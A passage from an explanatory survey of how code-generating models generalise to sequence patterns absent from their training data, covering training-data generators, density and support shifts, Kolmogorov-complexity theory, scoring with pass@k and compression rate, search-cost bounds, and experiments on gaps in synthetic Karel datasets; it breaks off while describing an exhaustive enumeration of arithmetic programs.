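# How well code-generating models generalise to sequence patterns they were not trained on

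## The task, and what makes a pattern unseen

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of computer programs to meet a specification. In one of its simplest forms, a model receives a sequence of numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, and writes a short program to generate it. The program is correct if its output matches the sequence. Most of the models are language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text, including code.

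A program much shorter than its output has to exploit some regularity in that output, so the task is a fairly direct test of whether a model has found the pattern. Training examples are also easy to generate, because a computer can write random programs, run them and record their output. But random programs from one source produce some patterns often, some rarely and some never. A model that does well on the kinds of sequence it was trained on may or may not do well on the rest.

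Much of the evidence comes from a closely related task, programming by example, in which the model sees pairs of inputs and outputs but no description in words. For example, it might have to find a program that turns [5, 3, −4] into [9, 16, 25] by squaring each number and then sorting the results. The sequence task is the special case with one output and no input.

### A worked example

*The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the task with a sequence of 74 numbers between 0 and 255. Each number takes one byte (8 bits), so the raw sequence takes 592 bits. The program that reproduces it has six lines, each of which also takes bits to encode.

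| Line of the program | What it yields | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list: 152, 89, …, 13 | 22 numbers with no evident rule | 181 |
| Range from 110 to 173 in steps of 3 | 22 numbers | 24 |
| Range from 156 to 163 | 8 numbers | 21 |
| Range from 182 to 252 in steps of 5 | 15 numbers | 24 |
| Excerpt from the fixed list, starting at its fourth number | 7 numbers | 23 |
| Concatenation of the five pieces | all 74 numbers | 47 |
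| Total | | 320 |

(The original figure prints the end of the second range as 162, though the sequence runs to 163. The slip does not affect the price.)

Each line of the program uses 5 bits to name its function, plus bits for the arguments. A fixed list uses 8 bits per number, so a list of 22 numbers takes 181 bits including the name. Printing all 74 numbers as one fixed list would take about 597 bits, slightly more than the raw sequence. A program like this, which stores the sequence and prints it without using any pattern, is called a verbatim program. Most of the saving comes from the three ranges, which encode 45 numbers (360 bits in raw form) in 69 bits. A rule that assigns lengths to programs in this way amounts to a probability distribution over programs, or program prior. This one treats all functions as equally likely.

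Gzip, a standard compression program, needs more than 592 bits for the same sequence because it exploits repeated strings and frequent characters, and a steadily rising range has neither. A language model can also compress the sequence without writing a program. It predicts each number in turn, and a technique called arithmetic coding stores each number in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. The whole sequence takes 416 bits. Well inside the first range, the model gives the next number a probability of about one quarter, so storing it takes 2 bits. The jump from 173 to 156 takes 11 bits because nothing before it indicates the change. This method also requires the receiver to have the language model, whereas a program needs only something to run it.

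### How researchers make training pairs

A training example for this task is a program-sequence pair, which consists of a program and the sequence it outputs. Researchers usually create these pairs with a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language with a fixed list of operations for one kind of task. Each built-in operation is called a primitive. The DSL of Yoran and colleagues has primitives that create a sequence (a fixed list, a range, one number repeated) and primitives that modify one, for instance by reversing it, substituting a value, adding a constant or taking running sums. Other primitives filter a sequence, such as by keeping only its even numbers, or merge two sequences by concatenating them, interleaving them or adding them position by position.

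The next step is to sample programs from a context-free grammar, a set of rules that rewrite one symbol at a time without regard to its neighbours. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) uses a grammar in which an expression E can become two expressions joined by +, −, × or /; a function of an expression (sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm or square root); or the variable x. For example, rewriting E as E + E, the left E as x, the right E as sin(E) and the last E as x gives the program x + sin(x). Limiting each program to six operators keeps the set of programs finite.

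Yoran and colleagues' sampler draws between one and five starting sequences, with 5 to 25 numbers in each fixed list. It applies modifiers and filters with preset probabilities, then joins the pieces until it has used them all, concatenating with probability 0.8 and interleaving with probability 0.2. The researchers ran each program and stored it with the sequence it produced. When several programs produced the same sequence, they kept only the shortest. They also kept the evaluation sequences out of the training data. This process produced a million training pairs.

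A procedure that samples random programs and runs them to produce training sequences is a generator, and the set of sequences it can produce is its pattern family. Families differ a good deal. d'Ascoli, Kamienny and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Symbolic Regression for Recurrent Sequences*, trained models to write a formula for the next term of a sequence from its position and the terms before it. For 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 16 the formula is "previous term plus n". Their generator works in six steps:

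1. Draw the number of operators, from 1 to 10, and build a formula tree of that size.
2. Fill the tree with operators; for integer sequences these include addition, multiplication, integer division and remainder.
3. Draw how many terms back the formula may reach, up to 6.
4. Fill the leaves with constants, the position n or earlier terms, each with probability one third.
5. Draw the starting terms between −10 and 10.
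6. Compute between 5 and 30 further terms.

In this generator, a very short formula produces the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. The DSL of Yoran and colleagues has no recursion, so it has no comparably short way to write a long stretch of them. But it can easily interleave a range with a reversed list, which is awkward to write as a recurrence. Some of the most ordinary patterns from each generator would therefore be unfamiliar to a model trained on the other.

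Real data cannot supply program-sequence pairs. Yoran and colleagues cut recordings, articles and genomes into sequences of bytes to test their models, but nobody knows the shortest program for such a sequence, and no general procedure can find it, a result from the theory of Kolmogorov complexity. A program can always write out the sequence verbatim, but a model trained on such programs would learn only to copy. Researchers therefore rely on generators to produce the pairs, and worry about which patterns the generators leave out.

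### Levels of the unseen

A pattern can be unseen in many ways, and "generalises" means something different for each. The table gives a small invented example of each one.

| What is new | Training contains | The test contains |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sequence | ranges such as 3, 4, 5, 6 | 17, 18, 19, 20, from the same generator |
| Parameter values | ranges with steps of 1 to 5 | 4, 11, 18, 25 (steps of 7) |
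| Proportions | nine ranges for every interleaving | nine interleavings for every range |
| Length | runs of up to 25 numbers | a run of 60 numbers |
| Combination | "reverse, then repeat" and "add 3, then take running sums" | "reverse, then take running sums": 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 4, 7, 9, 10 |
| Composition depth | at most two operations on top of one another | running sums, reversal, running sums again: 1, 2, 3 becomes 6, 9, 10 |
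| Primitive | no operation that multiplies | 3, 6, 12, 24 |
| Source | sequences from random programs | samples from an audio recording |

The mildest test of generalisation uses new sequences from the generator that produced the training data. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested their integer model on 10,000 held-out formulas with up to ten operators, and its answers correctly predicted the next ten terms in 78.4% of cases. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that score, because the formulas and starting terms vary so much that almost every test sequence is new. But every feature of the test items was about as common as in training, so the score doesn't show how well the model handles other patterns.

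Even new parameter values alone can make a pattern much harder for a model. When the same researchers drew the starting terms between −100 and 100 instead of −10 and 10, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 30.5%, although the kinds of formula were the same and the tolerance for error was fairly generous. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect. Its models had to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a new input, without writing code. The sequences had 20 elements, shifted by 1 to 5 in training and by 6 to 10 in the test. Learning from the examples in the prompt and further training at test time each gave 100% accuracy on the familiar shifts and 0% on the larger ones, although a person would probably call both sets of shifts the same pattern.

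The change in proportions is a density shift, in which the test items are of kinds that occur in training but at different frequencies. In a support shift, the test items are of kinds that never occur in training. Voigt and colleagues define both formally. The training and test programs each come from a probability distribution, whose support is the set of programs with probability above zero. Under a density shift, the two distributions have the same support but different probabilities. Voigt and colleagues define a support shift as one where the two supports share no programs.

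The formal definition does not specify what counts as a kind. Voigt and colleagues describe every program by both the structure of its code and the shape of the function it computes, so a test program can be familiar in structure and new in behaviour, or the reverse. The choice matters for the generator of Yoran and colleagues, which includes fixed lists of arbitrary numbers and so gives nearly every short sequence some minute chance of appearing. If we looked only at the sequence, hardly any short test item would count as a support shift. It makes more sense to ask whether training included programs that use the rule behind the sequence.

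*ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest scheme for length, combination and depth. It uses two small languages, RobustFill for editing text and DeepCoder for lists of integers. It measures length in subprograms, not characters, so a model trains on programs of 1 to n parts and is tested on longer ones. The sequence can also be longer than in training, but this is a separate matter, since a very short program can print a very long range. Combination takes several forms. A model may train on programs that combine operations within group A or within group B, and then have to combine operations across the two groups. It may train on programs that place A before B, and then have to place B before A. Or it may train on an operation only in isolation, and then have to use it inside a larger program. Order can change the result. For example, squaring [5, 3, −4] and then sorting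 gives [9, 16, 25], while sorting first and then squaring gives [16, 9, 25].

Composition depth is the number of primitives applied one on top of another, which can differ from program length. A RobustFill program joins mostly independent pieces, so adding more makes it longer but hardly deeper, whereas a DeepCoder program keeps operating on earlier results. Depth is also easy to overstate. "Add 3, then add 4" looks like two steps, but "add 7" does the same in one. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) calls a program reducible if a shallower program in the same language gives the same result. For example, in its DSL of 119 primitives for grids of coloured cells, a vertical mirror flip followed by a horizontal one equals a single half-turn. A model can therefore use single primitives to pass a test full of reducible programs,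 even though the test may appear to measure depth.

A primitive may be wholly or partly absent from training. *ExeDec* covers the partial case, where training includes an operation but not all of its uses. *Shedding Light in Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis* (2025) gives the example of Scanl1, an operation that runs along a list and combines each number with the result so far. With "minimum", it turns 3, 5, 2, 4 into 3, 3, 2, 2. If training contains only that version, the test can use "maximum", which gives 3, 5, 5, 5. When the primitive is missing entirely, success depends largely on whether the model can build it from others. The formula-writing models of d'Ascoli and colleagues had no symbol for the inverse hyperbolic sine, but the model for decimal numbers produced an exact equivalent from a logarithm and a square root. For a Bessel function, which has no exact equivalent in its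 vocabulary, it found an approximation that holds for large n.

Sequences from another source can be new in all these respects at once. d'Ascoli and colleagues used the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of several hundred thousand sequences, and kept 10,000 that its editors label "easy". Even this selection includes the prime numbers, which their formulas cannot express. The unfiltered database also lists the stops on a New York subway line. When a model fails on such a sequence, the cause could be an unfamiliar parameter, a missing primitive, excessive depth or the lack of any short rule, and one cannot tell which from the score alone.

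Other researchers use coarser divisions. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems for language models, borrows three categories from Margaret Boden's work on creativity: exploratory generalisation (harder cases of a familiar type), compositional (familiar skills in new combinations) and transformative (problems that need an unfamiliar approach). *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) applies the same categories to a 4-billion-parameter model that writes programs to simulate bouncing objects. After training by trial and reward, how well the model generalised depended on the category. It fully solved 60–70% of the tasks that combined skills in unseen ways, but almost none of those with qualitatively new kinds of motion.

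### How to score an answer

Accuracy is the share of sequences for which the model's program outputs exactly the right sequence. A verbatim program counts as accurate because it reproduces its target. In the recurrence experiments, the formula instead had to predict terms the model had not seen, which a stored list cannot do.

A model can also make several attempts at one problem. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs is correct. Taking exactly k samples per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, take a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

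pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 samples of which 2 are correct, and k = 5, it is 56/252, so pass@5 comes to 0.78. The obvious shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67; on average the shortcut comes out too low. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out, the estimate assumes that the n samples are independent attempts at the same problem and that n is reasonably large relative to k.

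The meaning of a pass@k score depends on k. If each independent attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of success, pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is about 96%. Ma and Anand report pass@64, and Voigt and colleagues report pass@1, pass@5 and pass@10, so their figures are not directly comparable.

Unlike accuracy, compression rate accounts for the size of the program. Yoran and colleagues divide the encoded size of the program by the size of the sequence, so lower is better. If the program is wrong, they use the raw sequence in its place. In either case, they add one bit to record which of the two is stored. The 320-bit program above scores 321/592, or 0.54. A wrong program would have scored 593/592, slightly above 1. A model that fails on everything would therefore score near 1, which is no better than storing the raw data.

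Yoran and colleagues also report the encoded size of a correct program divided by the size of the gzipped sequence. They call this precision, but it is unrelated to the usual machine learning term. A value of 1.0 means the program is the same size as the gzipped sequence, and 2.0 means it is twice as large. The measure counts only correct programs, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy.

Both size measures depend on how one encodes the program. Yoran and colleagues gzip the Python programs that general-purpose models write, and measure programs in their own DSL with the table of encoding lengths from the worked example. The benchmark's public leaderboard, *The KoLMogorov-Test*, lets entrants supply their own compressor but adds the size of the decoder to the compressed length, because an entrant could otherwise hide the answers in the decoder.

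### Three kinds of model

What counts as "unseen" also depends on the model's training history. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns only from the generator's data. Voigt and colleagues trained small networks of 2 to 8 layers this way on a million programs, and d'Ascoli and colleagues also trained their models from scratch. Researchers know exactly what such a model was trained on, so they can place any test item at a definite level. However, these models are far smaller than those in everyday use and have learned nothing beyond the generated data.

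A fine-tuned model has already learned from large amounts of text and code before it sees the generator's pairs. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned one SeqCoder model from Llama-3.1-8B, a released model with 8 billion parameters, and another from a smaller model of their own, trained on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and code. A pattern absent from the fine-tuning data may well have appeared in that earlier material. Ma and Anand checked for this by testing their base model before fine-tuning. It solved none of the tasks in 64 attempts at each, so they credit the later gains to the training they added. That is reasonable, but the result does not rule out that the base model had learned something useful it could not yet apply.

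A prompted model gets instructions but no further training. Yoran and colleagues asked GPT-4o and three Llama 3.1 models for the shortest Python program that would produce each sequence. They thought it very unlikely that these models had been trained on many relevant program-sequence pairs, which seems right for arbitrary stretches of audio or DNA. The assumption is much weaker for common programming exercises. Voigt and colleagues cite research that found heavy overlap between popular coding benchmarks and training data, and when a developer keeps the training data private, outsiders cannot measure how much a test item differs from it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also date from 2024, so models from 2026 may score higher.

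## What theory predicts about transfer

### Why short programs predict

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then halts. This length depends on the programming language, so K(x) is defined relative to a fixed universal machine, one that can run any program. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, but the length of any program that outputs x and halts is an upper bound.

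In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used program lengths to define probabilities. His universal prior gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability that a sequence begins with x is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x.

A two-part code stores a program first and then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the data. Yoran and colleagues give its length in bits as −log₂ p(program) − log₂ p(sequence | program). The second term is zero if the program outputs the sequence and infinite if it does not, so under the universal prior the shortest code uses the shortest correct program. Minimum description length (MDL) is the general rule of preferring the hypothesis that stores the data in the fewest bits, including the bits for the hypothesis itself. In *Where Induction Runs Out*, Ganeshan (2026) encodes the Fibonacci rule this way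 in 22 bits, using 3 for its order, 1 for the degree of its coefficients, 12 for the three coefficients and 6 for the two starting terms. Listing the first 34 Fibonacci numbers takes 759 bits.

A short program that fits a long sequence is unlikely to do so by luck. There are 2^100 binary sequences of length 100 but only about two million programs of 20 bits or fewer, so at most about one sequence in 2^79 has such a program. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, applies similar reasoning to terms the search has not seen. A program is also unlikely to match those terms by luck, and it would have to be longer to store them in advance.

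Solomonoff's predictor weighs all programs by the universal prior and drops those that don't match the data. If some program of ℓ bits generates the sequence, the predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ). This probability is the product of the probabilities it gives to each successive term, and each wrong guess contributes a factor of one half or less. The predictor can therefore make at most ℓ mistakes, however long the sequence is. For a 22-bit program, the limit is 22 mistakes, which is very few over a million terms, but over 20 terms the predictor could get every one wrong and still be within the limit. The predictor is uncomputable, so any real model can only approximate it.

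### Why the language matters for short sequences

Changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program in one universal language can run in another with an interpreter in front of it. The constant depends on the two languages and not on x, so it is negligible for a sequence of a million numbers but can dominate K(x) for a sequence of 100. If those 100 numbers are between 0 and 255, they take 800 bits, as much as 100 characters of code, and few interpreters are that short. The theorem therefore allows K(x) to differ between two languages by more than the size of the entire sequence. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, also warn that the constant can be large for short strings.

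The synthetic sequences of Yoran and colleagues average 75.9 numbers, or about 607 bits. The theorem does not apply to their DSL, which lacks recursion and so is not universal. For a rule that the DSL cannot express, the extra program length can keep growing with the length of the sequence. Which sequences count as simple therefore depends heavily on the language of the training programs.

### What training on pairs teaches

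Suppose a generator draws program p with probability π(p) and runs it to get sequence x. A model sees x and gives each program a probability q(p | x). Training minimises the average of −log₂ q(p | x), the number of bits needed to store the generator's program using the model's probabilities. The best possible answer follows from Bayes' rule. For programs that output x, it is

π(p | x) = π(p) / (the sum of π(p′) over all programs p′ that output x),

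and for all other programs it is zero. For example, a generator might produce 3, 4, 5, 6 nine times as often from an ascending range as from a reversed descending one. The ideal model would then write the first program 90% of the time and the second 10%.

Genewein and colleagues review the equivalent result for models that predict the next symbol. They call it amortised Bayesian inference because the network does most of the computation during training and then needs only a quick pass over the input. The result assumes that the network can represent the ideal answer and that training reaches it. The same reasoning applies to models that write programs.

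The prior in this formula is the generator's own, not the universal prior. Yoran and colleagues tried to bring the two closer by making shorter programs more likely and giving every sequence some chance of appearing. They also kept only the shortest program for each sequence, which pushes the ideal answer towards short programs, but length is still measured in their DSL.

Training also weights errors by how often the generator produces each sequence. A model's total shortfall from the ideal is its shortfall on each sequence multiplied by that frequency, summed over all sequences. An error on a common sequence therefore adds more to the total than an equally large error on a rare one, and this largely determines how the model performs when the test data change.

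### Density shift: the wrong prior

A perfectly trained model would lose no accuracy under a density shift if it saw the complete sequence. It would still write only programs that output that sequence, though it might favour a needlessly long one. It can lose accuracy when it has to continue a sequence. The terms 1, 2, 4 fit both "double each time", which gives 8, and "add 1, then 2, then 3", which gives 7. If doubling was nine times as common in training but the test reverses the proportions, the ideal model assigns 90% probability to doubling, which is right only 10% of the time. One more term would distinguish the two rules, so this kind of loss is limited.

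If a model is imperfect, the shift can raise its failure rate. Suppose the training set has nine ranges for every interleaving, and the model fails on 2% of sequences from the same source. If all those failures are interleavings, the model fails on 20% of interleavings, so it would fail on 18% of a test set with nine interleavings for every range. In general, if no sequence is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the failure rate can grow by a factor of at most C.

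Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove a related result for models that predict the next symbol. They measure imperfection by η, the average number of extra bits per sequence that the model needs compared with the ideal predictor. Their error measure is the squared gap between true and predicted probabilities, summed over the whole sequence. If no rule is more than C times as common in the test as in training, the excess error is of the order of

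log₂ C + C·η.

The first part is the penalty for using the wrong prior, which is only 3.2 when C = 9. The second part is the model's imperfection, η, multiplied by C. For a single rule that makes up one millionth of the training distribution, C is a million. With η = 0.01, the first part is then about 20 and the second is 10,000.

Li and Teng show that for infinitely many rules, some predictor within the permitted η has an error close to this upper bound. Yet averaged over the training distribution, the excess error of any such predictor is at most about 0.7·η. A predictor can therefore have an excellent average score and still do very poorly on rare rules. Changing the universal machine is also a shift of this kind, with C as large as 4^c, where c is the constant for changing languages. If c is only 10, C can be about a million.

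Adding examples of a rare family of rules to the training data can tighten the bound. If the family makes up a share λ of the new mixture, its C is at most 1/λ, however rare it was before. This helps only if the model fits the new mixture as well as it fit the old one. For a pretrained model, nobody knows the exact training distribution or η, so the theorem supports a general expectation about rare patterns but not a specific figure.

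### Support shift: no training signal

Under a support shift, C is not finite, so the bound gives no guarantee. The model's answer to a sequence with probability zero under the generator does not affect the training loss. That answer depends on the model's architecture, the training procedure and what the model learned from other sequences.

Two networks that predict equally well on the training distribution can behave very differently outside it. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols from one kind of random source, and at that length the networks matched the best possible predictor, an exact Bayesian procedure that works at any length. When the test sequences had 1,024 symbols, LSTMs, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory, got worse gradually. Transformers, the design behind most language models, failed badly, probably because training had not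 included such high position numbers.

A network uses the same weights for every sequence, so what it learns from one kind can improve its answers on another. Theory therefore does not predict that transfer will fail, and only experiments can show how much accuracy falls under a support shift.

Giving every sequence a tiny positive probability in the training distribution helps little. A particular list of 25 arbitrary numbers between 0 and 255 has about a 2^(−200) chance of being drawn, so a million training pairs will almost certainly not include it. The model may still learn to copy such a list by training on others. But if the DSL has no short way to express a sequence's rule, as with the prime numbers, even an ideal model would tend to write a program that mostly lists the numbers verbatim.

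According to Genewein and colleagues, the right prompt can steer an ideal predictor to any single task in its training distribution, but not to a task that has zero probability under that distribution. But they consider the boundary of the distribution hard to determine for models trained on internet text.

### Training on a universal machine

One way to avoid support shifts is to train on data from a generator that can produce every computable pattern. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) trained networks to predict the next symbol in the output of random programs run on a universal machine. The networks did not write programs themselves. In theory, feeding random bits to such a machine yields sequences with exactly the probabilities of the universal prior, so an ideal learner trained on them would become Solomonoff's predictor.

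That result requires unlimited data, and limits on program length, running time and output length that rise towards infinity. It also assumes that the network can represent the answer and that training will find it, assumptions the researchers call unrealistic. In their experiments, programs in a seven-instruction language ran for at most 1,000 steps and produced at most 256 symbols.

Most random programs do nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore sampled programs unevenly, which increased the yield of interesting ones 137-fold. They proved that uneven sampling preserves universality under mild conditions, mainly that every finite string of program code keeps a positive probability, by showing that the new distribution equals the universal prior of some other machine. The long-run guarantee still holds, but its constant now includes the sampler's bias, and that constant is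 what matters for a sequence as short as 100 numbers.

After training on the universal machine's output, Transformers became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing strings. The researchers inferred that the networks had learned reusable patterns. This is plausible, but the gain was small, and the researchers don't claim that their networks are universal. The networks also made more errors on sequences generated by longer programs. The theory is therefore best read as an argument for varied training data. It doesn't establish that a finite network trained this way will handle any particular new pattern.

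### How many terms identify a rule

All of this takes for granted that the visible terms contain enough information to identify the rule. Ganeshan calculates how many terms that takes for linear recurrences with polynomial coefficients. Such a rule has the form

p₀(n)·s(n) + p₁(n)·s(n+1) + … + p_r(n)·s(n+r) = 0,

where r is the order and each p is a polynomial of degree at most d. The class includes the Fibonacci numbers, the factorials and all polynomial sequences, but not the primes.

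There are r + 1 polynomials with d + 1 coefficients each, so the rule has (r+1)(d+1) unknowns. Every run of r + 1 consecutive terms gives one equation, and n terms contain n − r such runs. Ganeshan also demands s spare equations, with s = 2, as a guard against accidental fits. The number of terms needed is therefore

n = (r+1)(d+1) + s + r.

The Fibonacci rule has order 2 and constant coefficients, so r = 2, d = 0 and n = 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The terms 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 give five equations for three unknowns, which leaves two spare. By Ganeshan's code lengths, the rule (22 bits) is shorter than the list after only five terms (25 bits), so the number of terms needed depends on the spare equations rather than on code length. Multiplying the whole sequence by numbers up to 10^12 doesn't change the result, because larger terms make both the rule and the list longer.

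The formula can fail when a simpler rule fits the opening terms. Ganeshan's example repeats the block 0101010, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and so on. An MDL procedure that reads one term at a time goes through four stages:

| Terms seen | Cheapest description |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | the list itself |
| 7 | "repeat with period 2" |
| 8 to 16 | the list itself |
| 17 onwards | "repeat with period 7" |

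The period-2 rule has order 2, so seven terms are enough to adopt it. It predicts that the eighth term is 1, but the actual term is 0. The true rule has order 7 and needs 8 + 2 + 7 = 17 terms. A test that stopped after seven terms would reward the wrong rule, and no method could distinguish the two rules using those terms alone.

The formula gave the exact point of discovery for 91.9% of the 2,465 OEIS sequences where the procedure found a recurrence and never changed it. It was never exact for the 315 sequences where the procedure changed its rule. Another 1,887 sequences fitted a recurrence at first, but no recurrence fitted all 30 terms. These counts suggest that about 40% of the sequences that ever fitted a recurrence later stopped fitting one. Ganeshan's abstract reports 89.98%, but that is the share of the 1,887 that still had no recurrence when at least 40 terms were available.

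The formula describes an exact procedure with a fixed set of rules, so it does not limit pretrained models. A model trained on the Fibonacci numbers may identify them after five terms because the sequence is familiar, but it would then misidentify an unfamiliar sequence that starts with the same terms.

### The cost of finding the program

A rule can be hard to find even when a sequence has enough terms to identify it. Leonid Levin's universal search, from 1973, tries all programs and gives more time to shorter ones. It finds a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps in about 2^ℓ · t steps, so each bit removed from the program halves the search time if the running time stays the same. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* gives the example of replacing a frequently used piece of code with a single name. If this cuts a program from 60 bits to 45, the search becomes about 33,000 times faster.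 The name also speeds up the search for new programs that use the same piece, which is one reason to expect transfer between tasks with shared parts. But it takes up part of the available code space, so programs that do not use it become a little longer.

In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) note that an efficient method for recognising that a short program exists does not automatically provide an efficient method for producing one. They also note that very general learning problems are intractable if standard cryptographic conjectures hold, though more restricted ones may well have efficient solutions.

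#### Gradient descent

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, compare the data needs of search and gradient descent, the usual way to train a network by many small adjustments. (Their paper appeared in October 2025 in an earlier version that called the method LLM-ERM.) Suppose a program of L symbols from an alphabet of size A generates the labels, and m labelled examples are drawn independently. With probability 1 − δ, the first program that fits them all, in order of length, has an error of at most

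(L·ln A + ln(2L²/δ)) / m.

For programs of length L = 20 written with A = 64 symbols, 1,000 examples guarantee an error below 10% with 99% confidence, but there are about 10^36 such programs to try. The bound also assumes that the examples are independent, and successive terms of one sequence are not.

Their result on gradient descent concerns hidden parities. The input is a string of n bits, and the label depends on whether an unknown set of k positions contains an even or odd number of ones. There are N = C(n, k) possible sets. The theorem covers a simplified form of gradient descent that adjusts one parameter at a time, using fresh random examples and gradients rounded to b bits. This algorithm needs at least on the order of √N / 2^b examples to reach an error of 25% or less on every hidden set, with a success probability of at least 5/6.

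For 10 positions out of 100, √N is about 4.2 million. Ignoring constants, the bound is then about 16,000 examples with 8-bit gradients, about 63 with 16-bit gradients, and less than one with 32-bit gradients. The theorem therefore cannot by itself explain why ordinary training fails on a problem of this size. It applies to pretrained starting weights if the fine-tuning takes the simplified form, but not to a pretrained model that reads the examples and writes a program.

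Singhal and colleagues tested that alternative with 200 examples, using half of them to choose among up to five programs written by a language model. When GPT-5-Thinking wrote the programs with access to tools, the chosen program was 100% accurate on the 10-position parity and on recognising 100-digit primes. A 75-million-parameter network trained from scratch on 100,000 examples fitted its training data perfectly, but scored only 50.7% on new parity examples and 59.9% on new prime examples, where guessing gives 50%.

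The networks differ greatly in size and prior knowledge, so the comparison does not isolate the training method. Primality tests are also standard textbook material, and accuracy fell to 80.6% when the label depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime. Tools mattered too, since GPT-5-Thinking scored 50.4% on the 10-position parity without them. With code, a model can compute the hidden positions from the examples instead of guessing one set out of 17 trillion.

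If each attempt has a probability p of producing a good program, on the order of 1/p attempts are enough to find one, though the method also needs enough held-out examples to recognise it. This guarantee applies directly to pretrained models, but p is unknown in advance and may be tiny for an unfamiliar rule.

#### Search by score

Silva's lower bound applies to methods that learn about a candidate program only from its score, which measures how much of the sequence the program reproduces. Evolutionary search and Levin search both work this way. The bound depends on the coupling width κ, the largest number of choices in a program that must all change together before the score improves. If each choice has d options and m of the combined changes improve the score, the method must try at least on the order of (d−1)^κ / m candidates in the worst case. With 54 options, a width of 5 and a single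 improving change, that is about 418 million.

In one of Silva's examples, a short program contains k hidden binary digits, and any error in them gives a score of zero. A method that looks only at scores needs about 2^(k−1) attempts on average to find the program, or some 537 million for 30 digits, which is too many to be practical. A method that examines the sequence can find it easily, because the first term of the output reveals all the digits after a little arithmetic.

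Silva also proves what he calls a conservation law. The bits of knowledge built into the search, plus the base-2 logarithm of the search that remains, must total nearly K(x). Each bit of knowledge can therefore at most halve the search. The proof assumes, among other strict conditions, that the score reflects only exact success and that a single program, as complex as the whole search space, generates the sequence. A pretrained code model reads the sequence itself, so neither the lower bound nor the law applies to it. Treating pretraining as built-in knowledge of this kind is an analogy that the proof does not establish.

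Another of Silva's results does apply to pretrained models. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, every polynomial-time method fails on almost all members of a certain family of sequences, even though a short, fast program generates each one. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it. The result concerns a specially constructed family and very large problems, so it does not indicate how often ordinary sequences are hard. Silva's system, which combines search guided by a score with direct analysis of the sequence, found programs shorter than the data that predicted held-out terms for 2,383 of 3,914 integer sequences and cellular automata. Many of the 3,914 were duplicates, and the system succeeded on 606 of the 2,095 distinct sequences.

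## Experiments with a fully known set of programs

Researchers can measure how much accuracy falls on unfamiliar programs only if they know what the training data contain. A random generator can leave gaps in those data that its makers never notice.

### Gaps in random training data

Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, found such gaps in the data for Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid of walls and markers. They reproduced a published model that is given five pairs of before-and-after grids and writes a program to turn each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It solved 73.5% of the standard test set. They then kept the test programs but generated new grids, with grid sizes and the numbers of walls and markers evenly distributed. Accuracy fell to 27.9%. On grids where most cells held markers, usually eight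 or nine to a cell, it could fall to 0.04%.

Changing the programs also exposed weaknesses in the model. Loops inside loops were rare in training, and the model solved only 0.64% of problems that needed them. It also failed on some of the simplest programs, which contain only actions such as "move" or "turn left". It solved 99.2% of the action-only programs in the standard test set, but only 16% of one-action programs and 73.1% of eight-action programs that the researchers generated themselves. Every training program had at least two actions and at least one "move". A random one-action program includes a "move" only 20% of the time and a random eight-action program 83% of the time, which is close to the model's accuracy at each length. Yet when the researchers added 20,000 action-only programs of every length from 1 to 20 to the training data, accuracy on one-action programs rose only to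 20%, so something else must have contributed to the failures.

Their main remedy was to discard most of the data with common features. If 1% of sampled programs have nested loops, one can keep all of those and about one in 99 of the rest. A model trained on grids with balanced features scored 69.0% on a test where the original scored 0.04%. The benefit was less clear on 36 exercises written for students, where the new model solved 7 and the original 4. When both had trained with varying numbers of example grids, the new model solved 11 and the original 12. The method also balances only the features that researchers think to list. Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, found the same problem in other program-writing models and judged the existing remedies insufficient.

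### Listing every program

In a small enough language, researchers can list and run every program. They can measure how far any test program is from every training program, without guessing in advance which features matter. Voigt and colleagues did this with the arithmetic grammar described earlier, which allows at most six operators per program. The grammar has no numerals, but its programs can still produce constants, since x − x is 0 and exp(x − x) is 1.

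The researchers ran each program on 10,000 random inputs between −10 and 10 and discarded those that gave no valid number on more than 95% of these inputs. They also removed exact duplicates but kept different programs that compute the same function, such as exp(x) × exp(x) and exp(x + x). This left about 7 million programs.

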